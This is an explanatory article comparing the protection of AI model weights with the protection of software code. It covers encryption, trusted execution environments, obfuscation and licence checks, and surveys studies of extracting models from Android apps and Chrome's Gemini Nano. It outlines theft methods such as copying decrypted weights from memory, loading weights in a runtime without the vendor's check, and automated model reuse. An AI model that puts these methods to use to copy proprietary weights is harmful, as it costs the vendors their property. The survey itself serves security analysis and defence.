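# Why model weights are harder to protect than software code

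## What model weights are and what the customer receives

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial neural network acquires in training. A language model such as Llama or Claude consists mostly of billions of these numbers, stored in large tables (tensors). A computer multiplies and adds them in a fixed order to turn a user's text into a reply. The weights are usually the main asset of the company that trained the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls from an American research institute, classes them as core intellectual property. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), training takes months of engineering, curated data and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, adapt it or sell access to it at almost no further cost.

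Many companies keep their weights on servers that they or a cloud provider run, and customers send in text over the internet. Other models run on a phone, in a web browser or in a bank's own data centre, so the company has to put the weights, in some form, on a machine that belongs to somebody else. It wants the owner to be able to use the weights but not copy them. Software publishers have wanted the same for program code for decades, and film studios for films. How much of their experience applies to weights depends on what a weight is and what a computer does with it.

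### One layer, worked with numbers

A neural network is a stack of layers, and a simple layer computes

y = Wx + b

Here x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights, b is a short list of further weights, and y is the list of numbers going out. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. The first row of W holds 0.5, −1 and 2, the second row holds 1, 0 and −0.5, and b holds 0.5 and −4. If the input x is (4, 2, 1), then

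y₁ = (0.5 × 4) + (−1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + 0.5 = 2.5

y₂ = (1 × 4) + (0 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) − 4 = −0.5

Networks put a simple step between layers. A common one replaces every negative number with zero, so the next layer would receive (2.5, 0).

The eight numbers in W and b are the weights. The architecture is the sequence of operations: multiply by a table of two rows and three columns, add two numbers, replace negatives with zero, and pass the result on. The runtime is the program that loads the weights and carries out those operations. Running them on a given input is called inference. With eight different numbers, the same architecture and runtime would compute something else. Training is the search for numbers that make the output useful. After training, the weights stay fixed, and inference only reads them.

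A language model repeats this pattern on a far larger scale and adds operations that relate the words of a text to one another. A single table in a small model can have 151,936 rows and 1,024 columns, or about 156 million weights.

### The parts of a running model

A machine needs four things to run a language model: a weights file, a configuration, a tokenizer and a runtime. The weights file is by far the largest. The configuration records the dimensions of the architecture, such as the number of layers and the width of the tables. The tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each a number, because the layers accept only numbers. It also converts the model's output back into text. The runtime loads the other three and does the arithmetic.

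Usually only the weights are secret. Two of the most common runtimes, llama.cpp and vLLM, are open source. GGUF, the file format that the ggml project publishes for llama.cpp and related programs, puts everything a runtime needs to load a model in one file. Its architecture field takes values such as "llama", "gpt2" or "falcon", which are all published designs. According to *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a file in Safetensors, another widespread format, has a readable header that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor, and a body that contains the raw numbers and no executable instructions. The encrypted variant that Zhu and colleagues designed encrypts only the numbers and leaves the header readable, because loading software depends on it.

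What a company can keep secret besides the weights depends on where its model came from. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models from scratch and may keep the architecture and the runtime private too. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* says that the provider's own components that handle the weights may warrant the same protection as the weights. Many smaller firms instead take an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and train it further on private medical, legal or financial data, so they have little in the model to keep secret except the weights they changed.

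The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, and 35 GB at 4 bits. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the same two figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantisation, reduces their precision somewhat, and 4-bit files are slightly larger in practice because they also hold scaling factors. Going from 16 bits to 8 saves about half the space, according to Hugging Face's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, the page for one model converted this way.

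These files are large compared with program code but still small enough to steal easily. A USB stick can hold 35 GB, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under five minutes. The full 140 GB takes about nineteen minutes.

### How a model reaches its users

| Way of delivery | Who holds the weights file | Who controls the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The provider, often on a cloud company's disks | The provider runs the software; the cloud company owns the hardware |
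| Phone app | The user, in the phone's storage | The user, within limits set by the phone's maker |
| Browser download | The user, on an ordinary disk | The user |
| Customer's own server | The customer | The customer's administrators |
| Vendor-run machines in the customer's building | The vendor, on disks inside the customer's building | The vendor runs the machines; the customer controls the room |
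| Machine with no network | The customer | The customer, beyond the vendor's reach after delivery |

With a hosted service, the customer receives only the model's answers. A competitor can still train a new model on those answers, a technique called distillation, but the weights stay with the provider.

Browser delivery puts weights on the machines of people who may not know they have them. Google's Chrome automatically downloads a file named weights.bin, which lets Google's small Gemini Nano model run locally. Kerns (2026) reports in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* that the installed model takes about 4 GB and the download needs about 20 GB of free space. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* adds that any HTTPS website the user visits can run the model without asking for consent. Phone apps also deliver weights, on a smaller scale, either inside the app or in a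 download after installation.

A customer may house a server that holds model weights without controlling it. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced AI Factories, for which the customer provides data-centre space and power while AWS installs and manages the machines (AWS, 2025). A year later it added Anthropic's Claude models to the service, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming to it as well. Weights that had run only in the cloud now sit in customers' buildings, but AWS still operates the computers that hold them. Сизов (2026) reports in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that Amazon presents its Nitro v7 isolation hardware as one reason Anthropic agreed to this for the first time. The isolation described there prevents AWS and Anthropic from accessing the customer's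 data. Presumably, the customer cannot access the weights largely because its staff do not administer the machines.

Other vendors put closed models on hardware the customer holds and rely on the chips to protect the models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Deepgram, whose voice models run in regulated companies' own facilities, and a joint offering from Dell and SpaceXAI.

A vendor has the least control over its weights when they run on a machine with no network connection. Microsoft's guidance treats releasing weights to a customer's machine as a lease that lapses unless the machine keeps supplying fresh evidence that it is in an approved state. A disconnected machine cannot send the vendor this evidence or receive a revocation, so every check has to run locally, on equipment the customer controls.

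Although local models cause trouble for vendors, customers have several reasons to want them, most often privacy and regulation. The Turkish bank Akbank uses Claude through AI Factories for customer support and risk management. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes this choice to strict rules, including limits on where data may be kept. Microsoft lists cost, choice of model, sovereignty, latency (the delay of a round trip to a distant server) and the ability to work without a connection, which a factory line or a vehicle may need. NVIDIA, which sells chips to this market, adds that running models locally frees heavy users from metered charges and makes their costs easier to predict.

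Open-weight models put commercial pressure on vendors of closed models to deliver those models locally. A bank can download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware without sending customer records to an AI company. A vendor that refuses local delivery protects its weights but may lose the sale.

### The customer as the possible thief

A threat model specifies whom a protection has to stop and what that person can do. In ordinary encrypted communication, the sender and recipient trust each other, and the attacker is a third party. When a model is delivered to run locally, the potential attacker is the paying customer, who owns the machine on which the weights run. The vendor has to supply everything that inference requires, including the weights, while preventing the customer from extracting them. Film studios face the same difficulty with digital rights management, the technical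 locks on films and music.

The machine's owner can read the disk, install other software, inspect the memory of running programs, replace drivers and open the case. The owner can take as long as necessary, and a failed attempt normally has no consequences. One successful copy is enough, because it works as well as the original and needs no further contact with the vendor. Most customers will never try to copy the weights, but the vendor has to plan for a dishonest administrator on the customer's staff, or an intruder who breaks into the customer's network and gains the same powers.

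Many proposed protections assume an attacker weaker than a paying customer, and their results hold only for that attacker. Zhu and colleagues suppose an attacker who has the complete encrypted file but no key, such as a stranger who finds the file on a public download site. A paying customer has both, because their scheme delivers the master key to authorised users so that their machines can decrypt the model. Jain and colleagues consider a provider that rents machines and trusts its own operating system and drivers, but not the surrounding hardware. They state that an attacker who has taken over the operating system can defeat their defence, and a customer who owns the server already controls its operating system.

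RAND's catalogue recommends keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, but a company that sells a local model has given up that option.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group, defines three states of data: data in storage is at rest, data crossing a network is in transit, and data that a processor is working on is in use. Encryption for the first two states is mature and adds little overhead, and RAND recommends it for weights in both. A vendor can encrypt the file before sending it, send it over an encrypted connection, and keep it encrypted on the customer's disk, so that someone who steals the disk without the key can't read the weights.

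When the customer asks the model a question, the runtime needs W. A computer stores the weight 0.5 from the small layer above as the sixteen bits 0011100000000000. AES-GCM, the cipher that Zhu and colleagues use, flips each bit of the data or leaves it unchanged, depending on a bit derived from the key. If the bits derived from the key are 1111011001011010, the encrypted weight is 1100111001011010, which a processor would read as −25.40625. With that value in place of 0.5 in the first row of the layer, y₁ would be −101.125 instead of 2.5. With all eight weights encrypted, the output would be noise. The runtime therefore has to decrypt the weight to 0.5 before it multiplies, and from then on the true value is in the machine's memory. Attoresi writes in *Confidential computing*, for the European Data Protection Supervisor, that data is normally processed in clear text, and this includes weights.

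The weights also stay exposed for a long time. Zhu and colleagues' software decrypts each tensor when a program first asks for it and keeps the decrypted version in memory for later use. In their tests, loading a 32-billion-weight model into PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, took 95 seconds from the encrypted file and under two seconds from an unencrypted one. An operator can accept that delay once, at start-up, but decrypting the weights again for every token would be too slow. At the speed they measured for decryption alone, about 300 MiB in 0.055 seconds, the 140 GB of a 70-billion-weight model would take about 25 seconds per token. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but each weight would still have to be in decrypted form when it is multiplied. Jain and colleagues explain that on a typical inference server, the weights move to the memory of the GPU (the processor that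 does most of the arithmetic) when the service starts and remain there through possibly millions of requests.

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with numbers that stay encrypted throughout, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which one pass through a model of about 100 million weights took several minutes. A 70-billion-weight model is about 700 times larger and needs a pass for every token it produces.

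The practical alternative is to process unencrypted weights but hide them from the machine's owner inside a hardware-isolated area called a trusted execution environment. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the technique shields data from direct inspection by an administrator, but notes vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) acknowledges that the technique does not stop every physical attack and depends in part on the data centre's physical security, which the customer controls when the model runs on the customer's premises.

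## How protecting weights differs from protecting program code

Long before anyone shipped a language model, software publishers were shipping valuable programs to customers they could not trust, mostly without special hardware. Researchers call a dishonest customer who controls the machine a man-at-the-end attacker. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, reviewed 571 papers on disguising and analysing programs. They accept that such an attacker always succeeds given enough time and resources, so publishers try to make the attack cost more than it earns. Abrath, Coppens and colleagues (2020), in *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection*, count a protection as successful if it holds long enough for the publisher to make a healthy profit, even if attackers later break it.

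Publishers create this delay by combining several protections. They compile the program, obscure its code, spread licence checks through it, keep part of it on a server and update it often. Each protection depends on some property of program code, and weights lack most of these properties.

### Compilation

A programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Publishers ship the instructions and keep the source. The translation discards variable names, data types and much of the program's structure. Decompilers try to reverse it, but *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) notes that decompiled code mainly helps people read a program and seldom compiles again. A pirate can run the program without the source, but compilation makes it harder to remove protections such as a licence check or to change what the program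 does.

Weights are unreadable too. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, observes that even a skilled machine-learning engineer could not tell what weights mean by looking at them. This hardly hinders a thief, because a weights file contains no check to remove, and a thief can change the model without reading it by training it further, which is called fine-tuning.

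In the small layer worked through earlier, the weights 0.5, −1 and 2, plus the added number 0.5, turn the input (4, 2, 1) into a first output of 2.5. If the thief wants 3 instead, training software measures the error, 0.5, and moves each weight in proportion to that error and to the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.02, the weights become 0.54, −0.98 and 2.01, the added number becomes 0.51, and the output rises to 2.72. After five rounds it is 2.97. A language model has billions of weights, but the thief still needs only example texts and a computer. To make a comparable change to a compiled program, the thief would have to reverse engineer it, which means working out from the instructions how the program functions.

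A vendor can also compile a model. Some compilers merge the architecture and the weights into one executable program, which leaves no separate weights file to copy. Liu and colleagues built a decompiler for these programs and tested it on 65 of them. It recovered over 100 million weights from VGG, an image-recognition network, with an error rate below 0.1% for one compiler and no errors for another. Almost all the recovered models could be recompiled into programs that behaved identically. The approach works because neural networks use operations with exact mathematical definitions, which stay the same however a compiler arranges the instructions.

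The regularity of the computation also helps the attacker. An ordinary program takes different paths for different inputs, and an analyst may never trigger some of them. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *NeuroDeX* that any valid input runs through every part of the networks they studied. They rebuilt 88 compiled models almost exactly, but their versions of eight quantised models were only functionally similar, with an average accuracy of 72%. Both teams worked with the output of standard compilers, and Liu and colleagues left deliberately disguised executables to future work.

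### Obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to follow. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) gives the example of a short sorting routine made of two nested loops. The obfuscated version jumps between scattered fragments, uses longer equivalents in place of simple instructions, and contains false branches. This slows attackers who have to understand the code before they can alter it.

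A vendor can disguise weights too, but a thief can still use the disguised version. If the vendor swaps the two rows of W in the small layer, and the two numbers in b, the layer's outputs come out in reverse order. Swapping the matching columns in the next layer's table cancels the effect, so the network gives the same answers as before. Any runtime that could load the original file can load the disguised one, so a stolen copy is just as useful. If the disguise makes ordinary runtimes produce nonsense, the vendor's own runtime has to undo it, and the vendor then has to protect the secret in that runtime's code.

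*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty of protecting weights to how neural networks compute. Obfuscation of ordinary software uses separate execution paths and complicated control flow, whereas a neural network performs one continuous calculation. Cryptographers have designed stronger kinds of obfuscation, but De Sutter and colleagues consider them far from ready for widespread use.

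Obfuscation helps more when the architecture is private, because a thief has to work out the sequence of operations before using the weights, and an obfuscated runtime can make that slow. But the thief only has to do this once, and vendors who start from an open-weight model have no private architecture to hide.

### One licence check on two products

Suppose a company sells law firms two products for reviewing contracts. One is a program with hand-written rules, and the other is a language model that the company fine-tuned on contracts. Both come with the same licence check. The licence is a file with an expiry date and the company's digital signature. At start-up, the software verifies the signature, compares the date with the clock and stops if either test fails.

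In the simplest version of the program, the check ends in a single branch, where the processor either continues or exits. A cracker who finds the branch can change it so that the program always continues. The vendor can respond by repeating the check in dozens of places. It can also have the program calculate checksums of its own code while it runs, which *N-Version Obfuscation* (2015) describes as a popular way to detect tampering. The vendor can also make useful functions depend on the licence. If the program uses the signature to work out which rule applies to which clause, a cracker who deletes the check gets a program that applies the wrong rules.

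These defences work because the rules exist only inside the vendor's program, where the vendor can mix them with as many checks as it likes. A cracker has to disable the checks without breaking the rest of the program. With Denuvo, a commercial protection for computer games, a cracker who has worked out one mechanism still faces hundreds of checks and false branches, according to Antipov in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать*.

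For the language model, the vendor puts the check in the runtime that it ships with the weights. The law firm's administrator instead opens the weights file in llama.cpp, a free runtime without the check, and the model answers as before. The administrator has not altered any of the vendor's software, and more checks in the vendor's runtime would have made no difference. The vendor can write the licence terms into the weights file, but a runtime can load the weights without enforcing those terms. The weights can't enforce them either, because they are numbers used in arithmetic such as y = Wx + b, which can't read a clock, verify a signature or stop a program.

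Cheng and colleagues express the same design as a formula. For an input x and a permission p, the product returns the model's answer, M(x), if p is valid, and nothing otherwise. They call removing this check trivial for anyone who can see the whole product, because deleting the condition leaves M. They would prefer a design that ties the permission so closely to the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model, but this is much harder to build.

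The vendor can then encrypt the weights file and release the key only after the licence check has passed, so that llama.cpp can't use the file on the disk. But the law firm has a valid licence, and the first legitimate start-up loads the decrypted weights into memory. If the administrator copies them from there and saves them in a format that llama.cpp reads, the expiry date has no effect on the copy, because it contains only numbers and no licence check. A publisher can encrypt a program too, and a cracker can copy the decrypted code from memory in much the same way, but the copied program still contains its checks.

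A leak in January 2024 showed how easily people can run a model once they have a copy of its weights. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that an employee of an early-access customer of Mistral, a French AI company, released one of Mistral's models without permission. Mistral had made the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further. Outsiders soon had it running, and in most of their first tests it equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. The copy carried a watermark and had lost some precision through quantisation, but neither prevented people from using it.

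### Server-side functions and updates

A publisher can leave part of a program out of what it ships. Abrath and colleagues built a system that cuts blocks of code out of an app and sends them from a server when the running app needs them. The server can send a different version each time, so a script written to attack one version may fail on the next. Attackers who want the whole program have to make it request every missing block, though a normal run may use only a few. The researchers assume that the app is always online, as a video-streaming app is.

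If an ordinary language model's layers were sent to a customer's machine only as they were needed, the machine would have all of them by the end of the first token, because producing a token uses every layer. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, but a varied set of questions would soon require the rest.

The vendor could instead keep a few layers on its server permanently. Each token would then need a round trip to the server. If a trip takes 50 milliseconds, a model that produces one token at a time can generate at most 20 tokens per second, however fast the customer's hardware is. The customer would also lose the offline use and some of the privacy that made a local model attractive. A route-planning program can work with one request to its server per journey, so splitting it inconveniences the user much less.

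Frequent updates protect software by making old copies less valuable. A cracked program may stop working with the publisher's online service, it misses security fixes, and the cracker may have to start again with each new version. Copied weights don't need updates to give the same quality of answer years later, as long as some runtime still supports the architecture. The vendor can't recall them, either. According to a RAND report on securing model weights, a leading model had already leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice.

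Copied weights lose value as better models appear, which helps a vendor that improves its models quickly. But if the vendor delivers each new model to the same customers, a dishonest customer gets another complete file to copy.

### Software is cracked too

Ordinary software is not safe either. Abrath and colleagues cite an industry study that estimated that 37% of the software on the world's computers was unlicensed. In September 2026 Denuvo sued a cracker known as voices38 for allegedly bypassing its protection on at least 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

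How long Denuvo delays a crack varies widely. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that voices38 needed a month to crack *Pragmata*, while a new *LEGO Batman* game was cracked almost as soon as it came out. *Mortal Kombat 1*, released in 2023, was among six games cracked within a day in September 2026. Piracy does the most financial damage in the first weeks of sales, so a month's delay can be worth paying for. Some publishers remove Denuvo after half a year. A company that sells a model for several years benefits much less from a month's delay.

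Other pirates left the games' checks in place and wrote a driver that runs deep inside Windows, intercepts Denuvo's checks and supplies acceptable answers. This resembles replacing a model's runtime, because the attacker changes the software around the protected product and leaves the product alone. The method is riskier for users, who have to turn off some of Windows' security features, and it may also carry more legal risk for the people who write the driver. The group behind the bypasses has reportedly shut down, and a member named legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). But voices38 responded to the lawsuit by announcing that everything would continue as normal.

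AI is making code easier to reverse engineer. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers reconstructed the source code of games, has closed. Reconstructing a moderately sized game used to take several people years. The site's administrator wrote that recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had sped up the work so much that they had broken the community side of it.

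In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on two small programs that human analysts had already solved, and scored each analysis on seven points of understanding. The three best models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, matched the top human analysts to within one point. The models read as much of the code as possible at once, which is harder to do with large programs. Among 4,000 real programs, the share that was too long for a model that can take in a million tokens ranged from 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the type of software.

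Heavy obfuscation still seemed to offer some protection in the spring of 2026. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) predicted that AI agents would fail on obfuscated programs. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 preserved about 63% of a program's meaning under severe obfuscation, by the benchmark's measure. DeepSeek-R1 was already old by spring 2026, and newer models probably do better. The gap in protection between code and weights is narrowing, mostly because code is getting harder to protect.

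### What makes weights easier to protect

Program code is harder to protect than weights in one respect, because a competitor can rebuild a program without copying it. Koebler describes mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's creative software and Microsoft Office. Small game developers complain of clones whose makers never looked at the original code. A person can describe what a spreadsheet should do and have an AI write one. A description isn't enough to produce a model's 70 billion weights, so a competitor has to train a model, at great expense, or distil one from another model's answers.

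Distillation is a real threat because it lets a rival partly reconstruct a model's behaviour by observing it through a public interface, as The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* notes. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of using networks of mass accounts to take capabilities from Claude. But distillation requires many questions and a training run, and the vendor can at least watch for suspicious accounts.

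Weights are also well suited to staying on a server. A language model takes in text and returns text, so the vendor can keep the whole model and still offer the full service over an ordinary connection. Video editors and games exchange far more data with the user's screen, files and devices. Needing to exchange so little also makes a model easier to run on protected hardware. Abrath and colleagues objected that Intel's isolated enclaves restrict contact with outside components too much to protect all of a program's code, but a language model needs less of that contact.

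On a server that the vendor controls, the size of the weights helps protect them. If an intruder could send data out only by disguising it as the model's answers, at 1,000 tokens per second and about four bytes per token, stealing 140 GB of weights would take around 400 days. Source code is much smaller. In March 2026, a packaging error led Anthropic to accidentally release about 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming assistant. At 40 bytes per line, that is 20 MB, which an intruder could send out the same way in under an hour and a half. Size offers little protection when a customer has the server in its own building, because the customer can copy the disk.

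The Claude Code leak, which included none of Claude's weights, also shows that a product can depend on code around the model. Such code may connect the model to a company's documents, let it operate other programs or check its answers. Someone who steals only the weights still has to build or buy these parts. They are ordinary software, so they can be protected and leaked in the same ways as other code.

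### Where "harder" holds

Weights are most clearly harder to protect than code when a language model has a published architecture and is delivered as a file to a machine the customer controls, especially if the model is useful on its own, such as one that reviews contracts or answers medical questions. A vendor selling a conventional program to the same customer could put checks throughout the code that would take a cracker perhaps weeks to defeat, but the model's vendor can't protect the weights this way. If the machine is offline, neither vendor can use server-side functions.

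The difference is smaller for a model with a private architecture and a heavily obfuscated runtime, since a thief has to reverse engineer the runtime first. It is also smaller when the model is a minor part of a larger product. For example, a copied model that removes noise from photographs is of little use to someone who wants the whole camera app.

When a vendor hosts a model, it can protect the weights at least as well as it protects a program on the same server, so weights are not harder to protect than code in that case. A simple program that an AI can rebuild from a description may now be harder to protect than weights, wherever the program runs.

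Some conventional software has the same weakness as a weights file. A digital map or dictionary is mostly data, and once a customer extracts the data, another program can use it without the original licence check.

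## Copying models out of phone apps and browsers

Most of the evidence on how easily customers can copy models comes from Android phones. Anyone can download an Android app, unpack it on a laptop and run it on a phone they control, so researchers can test thousands of products without asking the companies that made them. These studies mostly cover small models, often under 10 MB, that recognise faces, read bank cards or retouch photographs.

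A thief can copy or use a model inside an app in three ways. The simplest is to read the weights file out of the app package. If the file is encrypted, the thief can wait for the app to decrypt it and copy the model from memory. The thief can also make the app run the model on demand, without copying it.

### Reading the file from the app package

An Android app package is an ordinary compressed archive. Unpacking it yields the program code, the images and usually the weights file. If the developer has not encrypted that file, a thief has a complete copy without starting the app.

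Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how often developers leave models in this state. They collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. These apps stored their models in many different formats, so the researchers needed a general test for encryption. They used entropy, a measure of how random a file's bytes look. If the byte value i makes up a share pᵢ of the file, the entropy is

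H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A byte has 256 possible values, so if all of them are equally common, each pᵢ is 1/256 and H is 8, the maximum. Encryption makes bytes look random, so an encrypted file scores very close to 8. Unencrypted weights files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers counted a file as encrypted if it scored at least 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which can also score high.

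By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unprotected. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. Sun and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may be more aware of theft or face a higher risk of it.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran the same software on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. They found some 16,500 model files but only about 3,000 different models, because many apps contain the same one. Roughly 8,000 of the files (48.81%) and 1,000 of the different models (33.83%) were unprotected. The unprotected share rose over the four years, even though researchers had already published several warnings.

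The counts presumably include many models that developers took from free public collections and had no reason to hide, so they overstate vendors' losses. Nayan and colleagues also point out that to use a copied model, a thief has to know what input it takes and what its outputs mean, which may require reading the app's code. This is often a small obstacle. Sun and colleagues judged that more than 81% of the apps they studied contained models that a thief could use directly, and tools such as REOM can convert a phone model into a form that is easier to modify.

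Encrypting a model file adds little delay. In a test by Nayan and colleagues, a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds. They consider ordinary encryption highly effective against large-scale copying, because a thief can no longer collect models just by unpacking thousands of apps. They suspect that many developers don't use it because the available tools each work with only one vendor's products or one machine-learning framework. Some developers who encrypt their models ship the key in the same package, where a thief can find it.

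### Copying the decrypted model from memory

The thief installs the app on their own phone, attaches a tool that watches the running program, and uses the feature that needs the model, which makes the app decrypt the weights. The tool then saves the part of memory that holds them.

Sun and colleagues built a simple tool of this kind to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no exceptional skill. For 12 of the 15 models they describe in detail, the tool captured the weights when the app returned a block of memory to the system without erasing it first.

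The paper reports that 66% of the apps with protected models still leaked them, but its counts give a lower figure. The researchers selected 82 apps, managed to trigger the model in only 29 of them, and recovered models from 18 of those 29. That is 62% of the apps in which they triggered the model, and 22% of the apps they selected. The sample was also not random, because they chose many of the apps for the popularity of their models.

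Those 18 successes still affected 347 apps, because app developers often buy models from the same few suppliers. One encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. The supplier of a shared model depends on its least careful customer to protect it, since a thief needs to copy the model from only one app.

Encrypting models more than once did not protect them. A loan app encrypted each of its models, packed several of them into an archive and encrypted the archive again. The app still had to undo every layer before it could check a borrower's identity card, and the researchers found six decrypted models in its memory. They contacted 12 vendors whose models had leaked and heard back from five. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for suitable hardware.

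When Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on newer apps, it recovered nothing useful. Their collection contained only 27 different encrypted models in formats the tool recognised, and they tested ten of these, chosen at random. Some apps blocked the tool or never ran the model. Others required a phone number from a particular country or an account at a local bank before starting the relevant feature. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory, because it searched for markers that newer formats may not use.

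Most of these obstacles would not stop a real customer. A bank's customer already has the account that the researchers lacked, and someone who wants one particular model can spend weeks on it. The failed test shows that copying from memory is hard to automate across many apps, but not that it is hard with a single app.

Side-channel attacks work out a model's structure, and sometimes its weights, from indirect signs such as the time each step takes, the power the chip draws or the pattern of its memory traffic. Nayan and colleagues tested two of these attacks. They reproduced DeepSniffer's published results on the original test models, but it failed on models from real apps because it could not handle their log files. DeepSteal, which recovers weights by causing errors in memory chips, supported only four outdated types of hardware.

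A phone's owner has little need for these methods when the decrypted model sits in ordinary memory. They matter more when protected hardware hides the model. Few phone apps could use such hardware for their models when Sun and colleagues did their study. More than half of the apps with models used the phone's GPU, which the protected hardware could not easily access.

### Running the model inside its own app

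In the third method, the attacker uses the model without accessing its weights. The attacker runs the app on a phone, feeds it a chosen picture or recording, and reads the model's answer before the app acts on it. The app finds, decrypts and loads the model itself, and it passes its own licence check because it has a valid licence.

In 2024, Ren, Zuo and colleagues published *DeMistify*, a tool that automates this. They illustrate it with a finance app that logs users in by recognising their faces. The app reads a licence file, verifies it, loads the model and passes it a picture from the camera. DeMistify starts from the code that runs the model and traces backwards to the few functions that set the process going. It then calls these functions in their original order, with a test picture in place of the camera's. The attacker does not need to have the decryption key or understand the file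 format.

The researchers began with 427,471 of the most popular free apps on Google Play as of September 2021. Software and manual checks narrowed these to 1,511 apps with working local models. DeMistify successfully reused the models in 1,250 of them, or 82.73%. The researchers counted a success only when the answers matched those the app gave in normal use.

Disguising the code did not protect the models. DeMistify succeeded with 88% of the apps whose developers had replaced meaningful names in the code with meaningless ones, and with 76% of the others. Custom file formats, which defeat many programs that read models, did not help either. The tool reused the models in 92% of the 1,025 apps with such formats, because each app could read its own format. Encryption seemed to help, as the tool succeeded with only 45% of the 85 apps that used it. But when the researchers examined 50 of the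 failures, they attributed them mainly to the limits of their analysis tools, so a better tool might succeed with more of the encrypted apps too.

This attack does not give the thief a copy of the weights, so the thief cannot fine-tune the model or move it to other software, and needs a running copy of the app to get each answer. The attack is still useful to someone who wants to sell the model's answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run the apps in the cloud and offer access over the internet.

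A model on the attacker's own phone is also easier to distill, because the attacker can query it any number of times without the vendor knowing. Ren and colleagues ran thousands of face photographs through one app's smile detector and trained a substitute model on the outputs. They then altered photographs to fool the substitute and tested them on the original. The altered photographs fooled the original 11% of the time when the substitute was trained on 3,000 photographs and 42% of the time when it was trained on 24,000, which suggests that the larger training set made the substitute more like the original.

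### The evidence in 2026

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 61 studies of attacks and defences published between 2019 and 2025. They conclude that encryption and disguised code are not enough to stop automated reuse like DeMistify's. They also note that memory and side-channel attacks that succeed in test settings often fail on real apps. They write that Nayan and colleagues extracted 16,500 models, but that number includes all the protected files, about half of the total.

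All four model-theft studies in the review date from 2024, and the apps they tested are older. Nobody seems to have published a more recent survey on the same scale, so the share of apps that leave their models unprotected today is unknown. Developers may have become more careful since, particularly with larger and more expensive models.

Attackers have better tools too. Much of the work that held researchers back was manual: registering accounts, finding the right feature in an app, and working out how an unfamiliar program stores its model. AI agents can probably do much of this now by operating the apps and reading decompiled code, which would make copying models from memory practical for more apps than the 2024 results suggest.

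### Gemini Nano in Chrome

A browser can put a model on far more machines than most apps can. In June 2024, Google added Gemini Nano to a test version of desktop Chrome. Users had to turn on two experimental settings to get it, according to Android Authority's *Here's how to enable Gemini Nano in Chrome for offline, instant chats* (2024). The model then ran entirely offline. In *Chrome Prompt Playground*, Willison (2024) found the model file, about 1.7 GB, in an ordinary Chrome data folder.

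People soon posted copies on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In mid-2024, the user wave-on-discord uploaded a 1.78 GB weights file (*gemini-nano*). Somebody else converted a copy to the Safetensors format, which took about seven hours and twenty minutes on a computer with 32 GB of memory (*Gemini Nano Safetensors*). A conversion program could not have interpreted encrypted weights, so Chrome must have stored them unencrypted. By November 2024, the user dejanseo had uploaded a later version of 3.17 GB (*gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin*).

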